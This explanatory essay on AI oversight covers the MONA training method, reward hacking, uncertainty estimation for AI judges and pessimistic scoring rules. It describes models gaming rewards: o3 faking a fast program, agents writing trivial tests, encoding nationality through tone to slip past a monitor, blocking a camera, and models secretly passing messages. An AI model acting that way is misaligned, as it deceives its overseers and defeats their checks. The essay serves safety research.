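# How an overseer should score AI actions whose consequences it cannot predict

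## What is a foresight-based reward, and when can an overseer not give one?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by scoring what it does. Each action earns a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with high rewards become more likely. After many rounds, the agent has a policy, which is a settled tendency to take certain actions in certain situations. In chess or Go, the rules determine the reward. Most useful work has no such rules, so the rewards have to come from an overseer, which can be a person, a group of people or another AI model.

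To give a foresight-based reward, an overseer forecasts how useful an action will be for the rest of the task and scores the action on that forecast alone. Much of the literature calls this "approval". Often, overseers instead wait until the agent has finished and score the result. Some safety researchers favor foresight-based rewards because an agent rewarded this way has little to gain from long schemes that the overseer cannot follow. But sometimes the overseer cannot tell where an action will lead, and it must still choose a score or decline to give one.

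### Reward hacking, in one step and in several

The case against scoring results starts from the fact that overseers usually measure a stand-in for what they care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some common examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code. An agent can often score well on the stand-in without doing the work. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), calls this reward hacking and defines it as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

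Current models do this often. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes one case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program looked up the answer the scoring code had already computed and switched off the synchronization the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. According to Rogero, by early 2026 METR was seeing Claude Opus 4.6 attempt a hack in about 80% of its tries at one early set of coding tasks.

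Developers mostly respond by changing the reward so that it no longer encourages the bad behavior. This works only while somebody notices the behavior. Farquhar and colleagues consider what happens once agents find strategies that no human can evaluate, and to do this they divide reward hacking into two types.

In single-step reward hacking, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. For example, a chatbot might get a good rating for flattering a user's mistaken belief. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several actions and receives a high total reward. At least two of the actions are needed to reach that total, and none is enough alone. For example, an agent might write weak tests for its own program and then write a poor program that passes them, when neither step would have earned a high reward without the other.

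The distinction matters because long hacks are harder to catch. Ten actions can combine in far more ways than one action can vary, and an early action can undermine the overseer's ability to judge later ones. A long sequence can also lead the agent into situations no human has met. The DeepMind researcher David Lindner said in an interview that people in such situations tend to trust the numerical reward more and their own understanding less (Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, 2025). How much easier single actions are to judge depends on how big they are. Farquhar and colleagues present the argument that single actions are easier to judge as a pragmatic one, and they tell designers to cut the agent's work into the largest pieces they can still evaluate accurately.

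### The MONA objective

Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It changes what the training algorithm maximizes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action at step *i* that maximizes the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … up to the last step,

where r(i) is the reward at step *i* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action can therefore earn credit for rewards that arrive much later, provided it helped to bring them about. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from this. So does the incentive for multi-step hacking, since the algorithm passes credit back to the preparatory steps of a hack exactly as it does to the preparatory steps of honest work.

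MONA drops every term after the present one, which amounts to setting γ to zero, and puts a forecast in their place:

r^I(i) + r^A(i).

Here r^I is the instantaneous reward, for what the action achieves immediately, and r^A is the foresight-based reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task. For an intermediate step, r^I is often zero, so the whole reward comes from r^A. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only where the overseer recognized an action's future value and rewarded it in advance. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this foresight-via-reward, in contrast to the foresight-via-optimization of ordinary training.

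A small grid game from the paper shows how MONA differs from ordinary training. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1, with a penalty of 0.01 per move. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the game continues and the agent can collect the reward twice. Suppose the intended route takes ten moves and the camera-blocking route takes twenty. Without discounting (γ = 1), the totals are 0.90 and 1.80, and ordinary training credits the camera-blocking move with part of the gain. Under MONA, that move earns −0.01 plus whatever the overseer adds based on a forecast of its consequences. An overseer who expects only one box to go into the hole has no reason to add anything for blocking the camera.

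Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval of its present action. MONA does not reduce single-step hacking, because the agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer right now.

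How well the agent performs depends on the forecast. If the overseer could perfectly predict what an ideal player would achieve after each action, MONA would produce an ideal policy. The paper proves that with a competent expert's forecasts, MONA does at least as well as copying the expert. In practice, the overseer might ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job, which is very safe but very restrictive. The overseer might instead ask how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this looser test to be the right choice in many cases, because people can judge plans they could not have produced. Lindner, for example, says he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent although he would never have come up with the idea.

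The overseer may put a great deal of effort into the forecast, for example by commissioning a research team or hearing the agent's own explanation. It should not use the actual outcome, because the reward for a step would then depend on later rewards again. When the DeepMind team scored a step by having a fixed model play out the rest of the task, the reward hacking returned.

### What the experiments found

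The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, all built so that multi-step hacking would earn more reward. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps were credited to earlier ones.

In the coding setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. In a typical case Lindner describes, the agent wrote a test with an empty list as input and zero as the right answer, then wrote a program that always returned zero. This agent earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good, held-out tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured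 reward but wrote better programs.

The loan setting was about hidden reasoning. The agent had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. The team had made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey it through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income left. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without nationality, and its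 decisions did not change when the team swapped the nationality label. In one run the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the nationality, which limits what this result shows about monitoring.

The difference between ordinary training and MONA was starkest in the third setting, the camera game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the DeepMind team's released data for a neural-network agent. Ordinary training ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% and intended behavior 7.7% of the time, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. Those MONA figures assume an overseer with exact foresight. Heath then replaced that overseer with a forecaster that had learned from examples. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time.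 Heath attributes the shortfall to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work. The 11.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a learned overseer could eventually reach. It does fit a pattern in the original experiments, where Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the forecasts and the short-sighted agent failed at the task more often when the forecasts were noisier.

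These experiments are small and purpose-built. Filan asked Lindner why MONA discouraged trivial tests in the coding experiment, since a trivial test is still correct and an overseer scoring only correctness should reward it just as much. Lindner agreed that training would then favor neither trivial nor thorough tests, and the agent's initial habits would decide which it wrote. He thought the scoring model had probably also rated thorough tests slightly higher without being instructed to, but the team had not run the experiment with correctness alone. He considered this preference realistic, since a human who missed the hack would still find the preparatory steps weird for the task and score them below steps that made sense.

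That is a plausible account of human scoring, and it means MONA's protection depends partly on an unwritten rule that overseers give lower rewards to actions they don't understand. Brilliant actions can also look weird, so the rule can penalize them too. The MONA paper openly accepts this drawback and gives the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and proved excellent. The paper considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025, because people could still detect and patch their hacks. Hacks have since grown longer. Rogero describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026, at first to pass messages to one another, before a crash in July exposed them.

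### Where the idea came from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the predecessor of this scheme in 2014, and it faced the problem of an overseer who cannot predict an action's consequences from the start. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the text of his proposal, describes a human named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, and has no goal beyond that.

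By construction, no other procedure could produce actions that Hugh would be expected to rate more highly. Christiano pointed out that this does not make Arthur optimal, because an optimal agent may do things whose good consequences Hugh cannot anticipate. In chess, for example, an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better. Christiano summed up the limit as the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because an action has to look good to both of them.

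He had several ideas for raising Hugh's side of that minimum. The ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can ask what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also rate Arthur's small internal decisions instead of his final choices, or use one trustworthy agent to help him oversee a stronger one. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that such methods go far enough. Taking up a point of Abram Demski's, he imagines an AI that is meant to invent futuristic nanotechnology and is considering an experiment on "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is made up to be meaningless to a human supervisor, so a faithful copy of that supervisor's judgment inside the AI could not evaluate the experiment either.

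Christiano also considered how Hugh should choose his ratings. In his example, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, and still 0 for needless caution, the expected rating of crossing drops to about −9 and Arthur stays put. Ratings therefore have to reflect the size of the possible loss, not only whether the action was right. Hugh knows the state of the bridge in this example, however. Christiano asks him to rate by the value of the possible outcomes to the extent that he knows them, which leaves open what he should do when he doesn't.

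### A slow database

Suppose a company assigns an agent to fix a slow database. The staff judge the database's performance by a dashboard that counts the queries that take too long. The agent can take one of two actions, and the overseer must score each before seeing any result.

Re-indexing means rebuilding the lookup tables that let the database find a record without reading every record. The overseer has seen it done many times and knows roughly how useful it is. It is worth 5, on a scale where the score equals the action's real usefulness.

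The agent might instead apply a new configuration, a combination of settings the overseer has never seen. This is an unfamiliar action. The overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that it really speeds up the database, which would be worth +10. It gives the remaining 20% to the possibility that the settings only stop the dashboard from counting slow queries. That would be worth −10, since customers would go on waiting while the staff believed the problem was solved. The average is

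0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6,

and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the possible values spread around the average, is

√(0.8 × (10 − 6)² + 0.2 × (−10 − 6)²) = √64 = 8.

For re-indexing the spread is close to zero.

MONA doesn't specify how the overseer should use that 8. Its objective takes a single number, r^A, and the natural choice is the average. An overseer that enters 6 for the new configuration and 5 for re-indexing trains the agent to prefer the new configuration. If the overseer's probabilities are right, this reinforces a hack in one such case out of five. The short horizon doesn't protect against this, because changing the settings is a single action, so if it is a hack, it is a single-step hack.

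Filan identified another problem in his conversation with Lindner. An overseer who can tell that an action will make the numbers look good, but can't tell why, might reward a hack, because the dashboard improves whether the action is a hack or a real improvement. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a hack will pay off has no reason to reward it, and one who foresees both the payoff and how it comes about will disapprove.

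The average may still be the right score. Over many cases like this one, an agent that averages 6 does better than one that gets 5, provided the 80% is accurate and −10 covers all the harm. But the overseer has never seen these settings, so the 80% is partly a guess. The harm may also go beyond one database, because the agent learns that silencing dashboards earns reward. Rogero cites work at Anthropic in which models that learned to hack their rewards became much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research.

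The overseer has four other options. It could score pessimistically, rating the configuration near the low end of what it thinks possible, well below the 5 for re-indexing. It could abstain, so that the action yields no training signal or goes to another judge. It could require the agent to explain why these settings should speed up the queries, and score the action in light of that explanation. Or it could let the change run and score the result it observes, though that may be only what the dashboard shows.

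## What exactly does the overseer not know, and can it tell?

In the database example, the overseer could list two possible outcomes of the new configuration, give each a probability, and see from the spread of 8 that it was unsure. Often an overseer has no such list, or its list leaves out the outcome that matters. An overseer can only allow for uncertainty it notices, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others.

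### Four kinds of ignorance

An action can be unfamiliar even when its effects are obvious. Suppose the agent proposes to speed up the database by deleting ten years of customer orders. Nobody at the company has done this before, but the overseer knows that the queries would run faster and the orders would be gone. Running the monthly reports on a spare copy of the database might be just as new to the company, and its effects would be just as obvious but entirely good. An overseer that marked down everything new would mark down both proposals.

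The agent can also take a familiar action in an unusual state. Rebuilding an index usually needs disk space for the new copy alongside the old one. If the disk is almost full, rebuilding the index can fill it and halt the whole database. The overseer recognizes a command it has approved hundreds of times and gives it the usual 5, but it may not have checked how full the disk is.

Sometimes the overseer knows what an action does but not why the agent chose it. Suppose an agent has tried thousands of settings on a test copy and now wants to set one memory limit to an odd-looking number. No engineer can explain why this number should work better than nearby values. It may suit the hardware, or it may have scored well only because of a quirk of the test.

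The hardest case is an effect the overseer has never thought of. A newly tuned database might answer slightly faster when a customer's record exists than when it doesn't, and an outsider could then identify customers by timing the answers. An overseer who doesn't know that response times can leak information will leave this outcome out of its forecast entirely, rather than give it a low probability. The forecast will still look precise, with no sign of the omission. Of the overseers in these examples, only the one puzzled by the memory limit will reliably notice that it is missing something.

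### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Researchers use the term aleatoric uncertainty for the kind that remains however much information a forecaster has. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a fair coin, which no amount of extra information would let a forecaster predict with better than 50% accuracy.

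The same numbers can describe both. The new configuration either speeds up the database or silences the dashboard, and reading the manual or running a test might settle which. Compare it with a maintenance job that the company has run for years, which is worth +10 on a random 80% of nights and −10 on the rest. Both have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 8. The difference appears when the overseer splits the variance (the standard deviation squared) into two parts:

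total variance = average variance within each hypothesis + variance between the hypotheses' averages.

For the maintenance job, the split is 64 + 0, because there is one hypothesis and all the variation comes from luck. For the configuration, it is 0 + 64, because each hypothesis predicts a definite result and the overseer doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

This matters because training turns a single approved action into a habit. Over 1,000 nights, bad luck averages out, so the average value of the maintenance job will be close to 6, with a standard error of 8/√1,000, or about 0.25. If the agent applies the configuration to 1,000 similar databases, the average will be either +10 or −10, because a mistake made in ignorance is repeated on every database.

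Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is difficult in practice. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a deployed language model is a single trained model, so the usual calculation finds no variation between hypotheses and attributes all the uncertainty to chance, even when the model lacks a fact. The split also depends on which hypotheses the analyst starts with. Separating them is still worth attempting because the remedies differ. An ambiguous request calls for asking the user, while a missing fact calls for looking it up or passing the decision on.

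### Can the overseer accept only what it understands?

Christiano objects that the natural policy of giving a low score to any action the overseer doesn't understand has no clear meaning. Any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, and the overseer can't rule out consequences it has never thought of. Even re-indexing changes where data sits on the disk, how warm the server runs and when each customer gets an answer, and nobody traces all of that. An overseer that had to understand every consequence would reject every action, including re-indexing, while one that only had to feel it understood the action would accept the change that leaks customers' identities.

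One reply is that the overseer could ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. People often act without knowing every consequence, and this would hold the agent to the same standard. Christiano answers that people who make a sophisticated decision usually know why it works, whereas training searches through many actions for ones that score well. Suppose one in 10,000 possible actions looks excellent to the overseer because of a flaw the overseer can't see. A person who thinks of ten actions has about a 0.1% chance of finding one of these. A search through 100,000 actions will find about ten, and they will rank near the top. Christiano accepts that a person who ran such a search would face the same danger.

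Another reply is that the overseer can trust experience, since similar things have worked before even if it doesn't know why. Christiano considers this reasoning too important to give up, but it reintroduces the original problem. Someone who tries many ways to protect a network and judges them by an attack detector may find one that merely disables the detector. That method would appear to work best because no attacks would be detected.

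The more promising reply is that a score doesn't need a line, because it can fall gradually as the overseer has less experience to go on. Suppose re-indexing has been done 1,000 times without a disaster. If it caused a disaster 0.3% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of such a record. So the overseer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, including disasters from causes it has never imagined. In general, *n* uses without a disaster support a limit of about 3/*n*, while a configuration that nobody has used has no record to support any limit. This gives the overseer a reason to treat re-indexing and the new configuration differently without completely understanding either. The reasoning holds only if the earlier uses took place in similar conditions and somebody would have noticed the harm. The full disk violates the first requirement, and the silenced dashboard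 and the timing leak violate the second.

### When some foresight is worse than none

Foreseeing more of an action's consequences may not always help an overseer score it better. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that an overseer can be fooled by the future it imagines, and Filan put the argument to Lindner in their interview. Suppose an agent has to write a bestselling book, and the overseer scores each paragraph as it comes. The agent plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will go on. Either the imagined propaganda persuades it, or it notices only that the book would sell. In both cases it raises the first paragraph's score, and training reinforces the plan to manipulate, even though the score includes no later reward.

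People can rarely imagine propaganda vividly enough to be converted by it. Ngo answers that an overseer whose forecasts are that rough can't reward detailed good plans either. An agent building a rocket has to make particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them, and an overseer who can't foresee the need has no reason to reward making them. Ngo expects rough forecasts to prevent useful work before they prevent manipulation, because he thinks engineering depends more on exact detail than persuasion does. But an overseer can foresee good sales without imagining a word of the propaganda, so it more plausibly rewards propaganda for the expected sales than because imagining it was persuasive.

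Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could be optimal under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, since Ngo's argument starts with an agent that is already planning to manipulate. Filan responded with a story he admitted was unrealistic, in which an agent that makes chemicals happens upon one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer foresees that it will feel good and approve, so it approves now. A slightly more toxic chemical then earns a slightly higher score, and training moves toward manipulation in small steps without the agent planning it. Lindner did not object to the story's logic and said that what matters is how likely such coincidences are.

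In both stories the overseer foresees the high score but not the harm. Filan called this the "middle zone of knowledge", and as with the dashboard, an overseer there does worse than one who foresees neither or both. A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Let *f* be the chance that the overseer foresees the high score and *g* the chance that it foresees the harm. If the two are independent, the overseer rewards the hack with probability

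*f* × (1 − *g*).

If *f* and *g* are both 0.1, this is 9%. It rises to 25% when both are 0.5 and falls back to 9% when both are 0.9. An overseer that steadily improves at both kinds of foresight would therefore become more dangerous before it became safer.

Lindner accepted the reasoning but expected overseers to be in the middle zone less often than on either side of it. He found it hard to think of cases where someone predicts the future very well but doesn't realize that the path there is bad. In terms of the toy calculation, he expected *g* to be high whenever *f* is. He accepted prediction markets as an exception, because traders bet on a measured result and needn't care how it comes about, so a trader who spots the hack will push the price up. Filan gave another case, where the agent founds a company or writes a program to pursue some goal. The overseer can confirm that the goal is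 right and that the company will probably reach it, but has no idea what the company will do on the way. Lindner said that this overseer is in effect giving the outcome reward early, that designers have to avoid this, and that he knew of no general way to avoid it.

His reply is convincing when applied to a person who thinks a plan through step by step. It is less convincing when applied to a model that learned to forecast from records of past results, because those records contain the scores but usually leave out how each agent got them. Such a model could easily have a high *f* and a low *g*.

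### Asking the judge how sure it is

According to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero on inputs like those a model trained on and high everywhere else. An overseer with such a measure could at least recognize unfamiliar actions. The simplest of several candidates is to ask an AI judge for its confidence.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that language-model judges systematically express more confidence than their accuracy supports. Even a small excess can change which action gets the higher score. If *p* is the chance that the new configuration works, its average value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which equals the 5 for re-indexing when *p* is 0.75. A judge that says 80% but is right 75% of the time would score the configuration at 6, when its average value is only 5, the same as re-indexing. The paper also reports that a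 linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, gives better calibrated figures than asking the judge for its confidence or comparing several of its answers.

Because calibration is averaged over many cases, a judge can be well calibrated overall and still be far too confident about rare, strange ones. Developers can correct a judge's confidence on tasks where they know the answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task still holds on another. An overseer facing an unfamiliar action would be relying on the correction to carry over.

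Using uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs also has a deeper problem, which is that being unsure of the answer is different from being outside one's experience. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained only to tell cats from dogs may be certain that an airplane is a dog, if the airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats. The model can also be unsure about an ordinary picture that is hard to classify.

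Measuring how far an input lies from past inputs, using the features a model has learned, doesn't always reveal that the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained an image model on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance measure ranked a random dog image as stranger than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), where guessing would get 50%. Training hadn't required the model to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. An overseer model trained to tell good database maintenance from bad could have the same gap, because that training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a faster database from a quieter dashboard.

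Training a detector on examples of strange inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the detector can also receive inputs unlike its training examples. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* warns that such a detector will probably do very well on the kinds of strangeness it has seen and fail on others.

### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

A method from 2026 measures unfamiliarity more directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, start with a reward model, which is a model that has learned to score answers, and freeze it. They then train a small second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the measure of uncertainty is the squared prediction error

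α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T is the frozen model's features and P is the prediction. The small network has only practiced on typical answers, so a large error suggests an unusual one. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning reward the agent for finding such errors, which they treat as a sign of curiosity. Yu and colleagues use them as a reason for caution.

They report how often the chosen answers were correct, which is indirect evidence of how well the measure detects strangeness. With 512 candidate answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, the answer the reward model scored highest was right 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer candidates. Ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 80.3%. On a much harder and mostly non-mathematical set of problems, again with 512 candidates, the reward model's choices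 were right 1.7% of the time and those based on prediction error 22.1%, although the small network had been trained only on grade-school mathematics. So prediction error does detect something that the reward model misses.

The measure is easy to spoil, though. Larger predictors copied the features about twice as accurately but led to slightly worse choices, because they also predicted the features of strange answers well. The measure may also be picking up something rather superficial. In one of the team's examples, the reward model preferred a long, wrong answer about loads of laundry, and the caution measure lowered its score, probably because it didn't follow the required format. A wrong answer in the right format would presumably look familiar. By the same reasoning, the measure might flag the harmless move of reports to a spare database but pass the re-indexing command on a full disk,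 unless the features include free disk space.

### Disagreement among people

If several people give the same action widely different scores, the overseer has some reason for doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines this spread with the disagreement among several learned estimates of an action's value, and discounts actions for which either is high. In a small grid world with deceptive rewards and three simulated annotators, this reduced an agent's visits to the traps by 93.6%. However, Singha assumes that the error in a reward is bounded by a function that rises with the two uncertainties. This rules out confident errors, which are large despite low uncertainty and matter most here.

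People also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with forecasting. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions from disagreement that reflects the annotators' own beliefs and experience. Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce the second kind. Some annotators are also more reliable than others. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate each annotator's reliability together with the reward and derive confidence intervals that take that reliability into account. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the intervals can't account for a consequence that no feature represents.

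None of these papers gives a detection rate for unfamiliar actions. There is reason to expect a low one, because ten engineers who have never heard of timing leaks will all agree that the faster database is fine. Human disagreement also doesn't reliably show where a model will perform poorly. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models and found that human-based and model-based assessments can differ.

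### Disagreement among models

The most common method is to train several reward models and see how far apart their scores are. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the standard version, which gives each answer a range from *r* − β*u* to *r* + β*u*, where *r* is the models' average score, *u* is the standard deviation of their scores, and β sets how wide the range is. A comparison between two answers counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap, and as "confident false" if it is also wrong.

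Suppose five reward models give the new configuration 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The average is 9 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so with β = 2 the range runs from 7.6 to 10.4. Re-indexing scores about 5 with hardly any spread, far below that range. But if all five models have learned to treat a quiet dashboard as a sign of a fast database, and the configuration only quiets the dashboard, its real value is −10. The models then rank the configuration above re-indexing with high confidence, even though it is much worse.

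In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving found that the models' average predictions were well calibrated, but their disagreement was only weakly correlated with their errors. The researchers suspected that the models were too alike because all of them had started from the same language model. Disagreement can still be useful, however. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles and similar methods generally picked out more reliable scores than random selection did, though results varied by dataset.

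A proof from August 2026 shows why no amount of refinement can fix this from the inside. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part *c* that all judges share and a part *u* that belongs to that judge alone. With *J* judges and independent parts,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

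Adding judges reduces the error from their individual mistakes but not the error they all share. Shared error doesn't show up as disagreement, and no analysis of the scores alone can reveal it. If every judge overrates an action by 5 points, the scores are the same as those accurate judges would give an action that is 5 points better. To tell these cases apart, the overseer needs evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the judges err.

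Shared errors are common in practice. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three AI models from different developers grade about 1,000 short answers. Their combined score was wrong in 156 cases. In 89 of those, more than half, all three models made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement about the verdict.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 models' judgments of the same factual claims. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but both models still accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family). On another measure, pairs from different families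 did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some of these errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both sentences, they must share an error. If both accept the false sentence and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Models trained to give consistent answers to such pairs mostly make the second kind of error, so the check is weakest for the judges an overseer would most want to use.

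The team then trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted, which is close to a direct test for confident error. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on claims from the datasets it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it hadn't seen. The detector is more likely to perform at the lower level when an overseer needs help with an unfamiliar action.

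## Should the overseer assume the worst?

An overseer that scores the new configuration 6, the average of its possible values, is using expected-value scoring. If its probabilities are right, no other rule earns more in the long run. Over 1,000 unrelated decisions like the one about the slow database, expected-value scoring earns about 1,000 points more than always re-indexing. Pessimistic scoring would train the agent to give up those points.

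Being unsure is not in itself a reason to score low. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two scores for an action whose reward is uncertain, and one of them rises with the uncertainty. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots.) To get the rising score, they suppose that an action's chance of success is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reward matters. Averaging over the possible rewards gives

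β log E[exp(r/β)],

where E is the average over everything the overseer thinks possible. With β = 10, the new configuration scores 8.1, well above 6, because the formula gives extra weight to the good outcome. Hahami and colleagues switch to a pessimistic score when they want to prevent reward hacking. The mathematics allows both, so the case for pessimism has to rest on what training does with the scores and on what mistakes cost.

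### Why the average can be too high

Training selects the actions that score highest, and those tend to be the ones the overseer has overrated. Suppose the agent can choose among 100 untested configurations, each really worth 4, while re-indexing is worth 5. The overseer's estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, so the best-looking configuration will score about 9, and training will favor it over re-indexing although it is worse. With 10,000 configurations, the best-looking one will score about 11.7. Picking the highest score creates this bias even when the overseer's estimate of each configuration is unbiased.

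A defender of expected-value scoring can reasonably reply that the original estimates were never true averages and that the overseer should correct them before comparing actions. If it knows that untested configurations are usually worth about 4, pulling each estimate toward 4 removes the problem. But this correction requires the overseer to know how unfamiliar actions usually turn out, and AI judges are often overconfident even about ordinary ones. Subtracting a safety margin is cruder but requires only a rough idea of how large the errors are. In this example, a margin of 2 standard deviations is enough to put re-indexing back on top when there are 100 configurations, and about 3.4 when there are 10,000. The right margin depends on how hard the agent searches, so no single value will suit every stage of training.

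The other reason to go lower is that the worst harms may be much larger than the gains. Suppose the new configuration has a 0.5% chance of permanently corrupting the customer records, a loss of 1,000 points. The average then falls from 6 to about 1. An overseer who knows about this risk doesn't need to be pessimistic, because the average already includes it, but one who has never thought of it will overrate the configuration by about 5 points. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 600 harmless uses to rule out a risk of this size, and the new configuration has none.

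Permanent harm also weakens the argument from the long run, which assumes that good cases will eventually outweigh bad ones. If every use of some action has a 0.1% chance of ruining the company, the company has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 uses. Wrongly rejecting a good configuration is usually less serious, because the company can adopt it later. In principle, an overseer could still use averages if it counted everything the company would lose in the future when scoring the bad outcome. Pessimism is a rough substitute for overseers that can't do that calculation.

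### Rules for scoring low

The most extreme rule gives an action the lowest value the overseer thinks possible. The new configuration gets −10 under this worst-case rule, and it would still get −10 if the chance of failure were one in a million.

A milder rule subtracts a number of standard deviations from the average:

average − k × standard deviation.

Statisticians call this a lower confidence bound. For the new configuration it is 6 − 8k, which drops below the 5 for re-indexing once k exceeds 0.125. This threshold is low because the two averages are only 1 point apart and the overseer's uncertainty is large. The score is −2 when k = 1 and −10, the worst case, when k = 2. Any larger k gives a score below anything the overseer believes could happen.

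Hahami and colleagues derive a rule that uses the whole range of possible values. They imagine an adversary who may change the overseer's probabilities to make the action look worse but pays a price for changing them. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is the lowest total of average reward and price that the adversary can reach, and it works out as

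−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For the new configuration with β = 10, this is

−10 × log(0.8 × e⁻¹ + 0.2 × e¹) ≈ 1.8.

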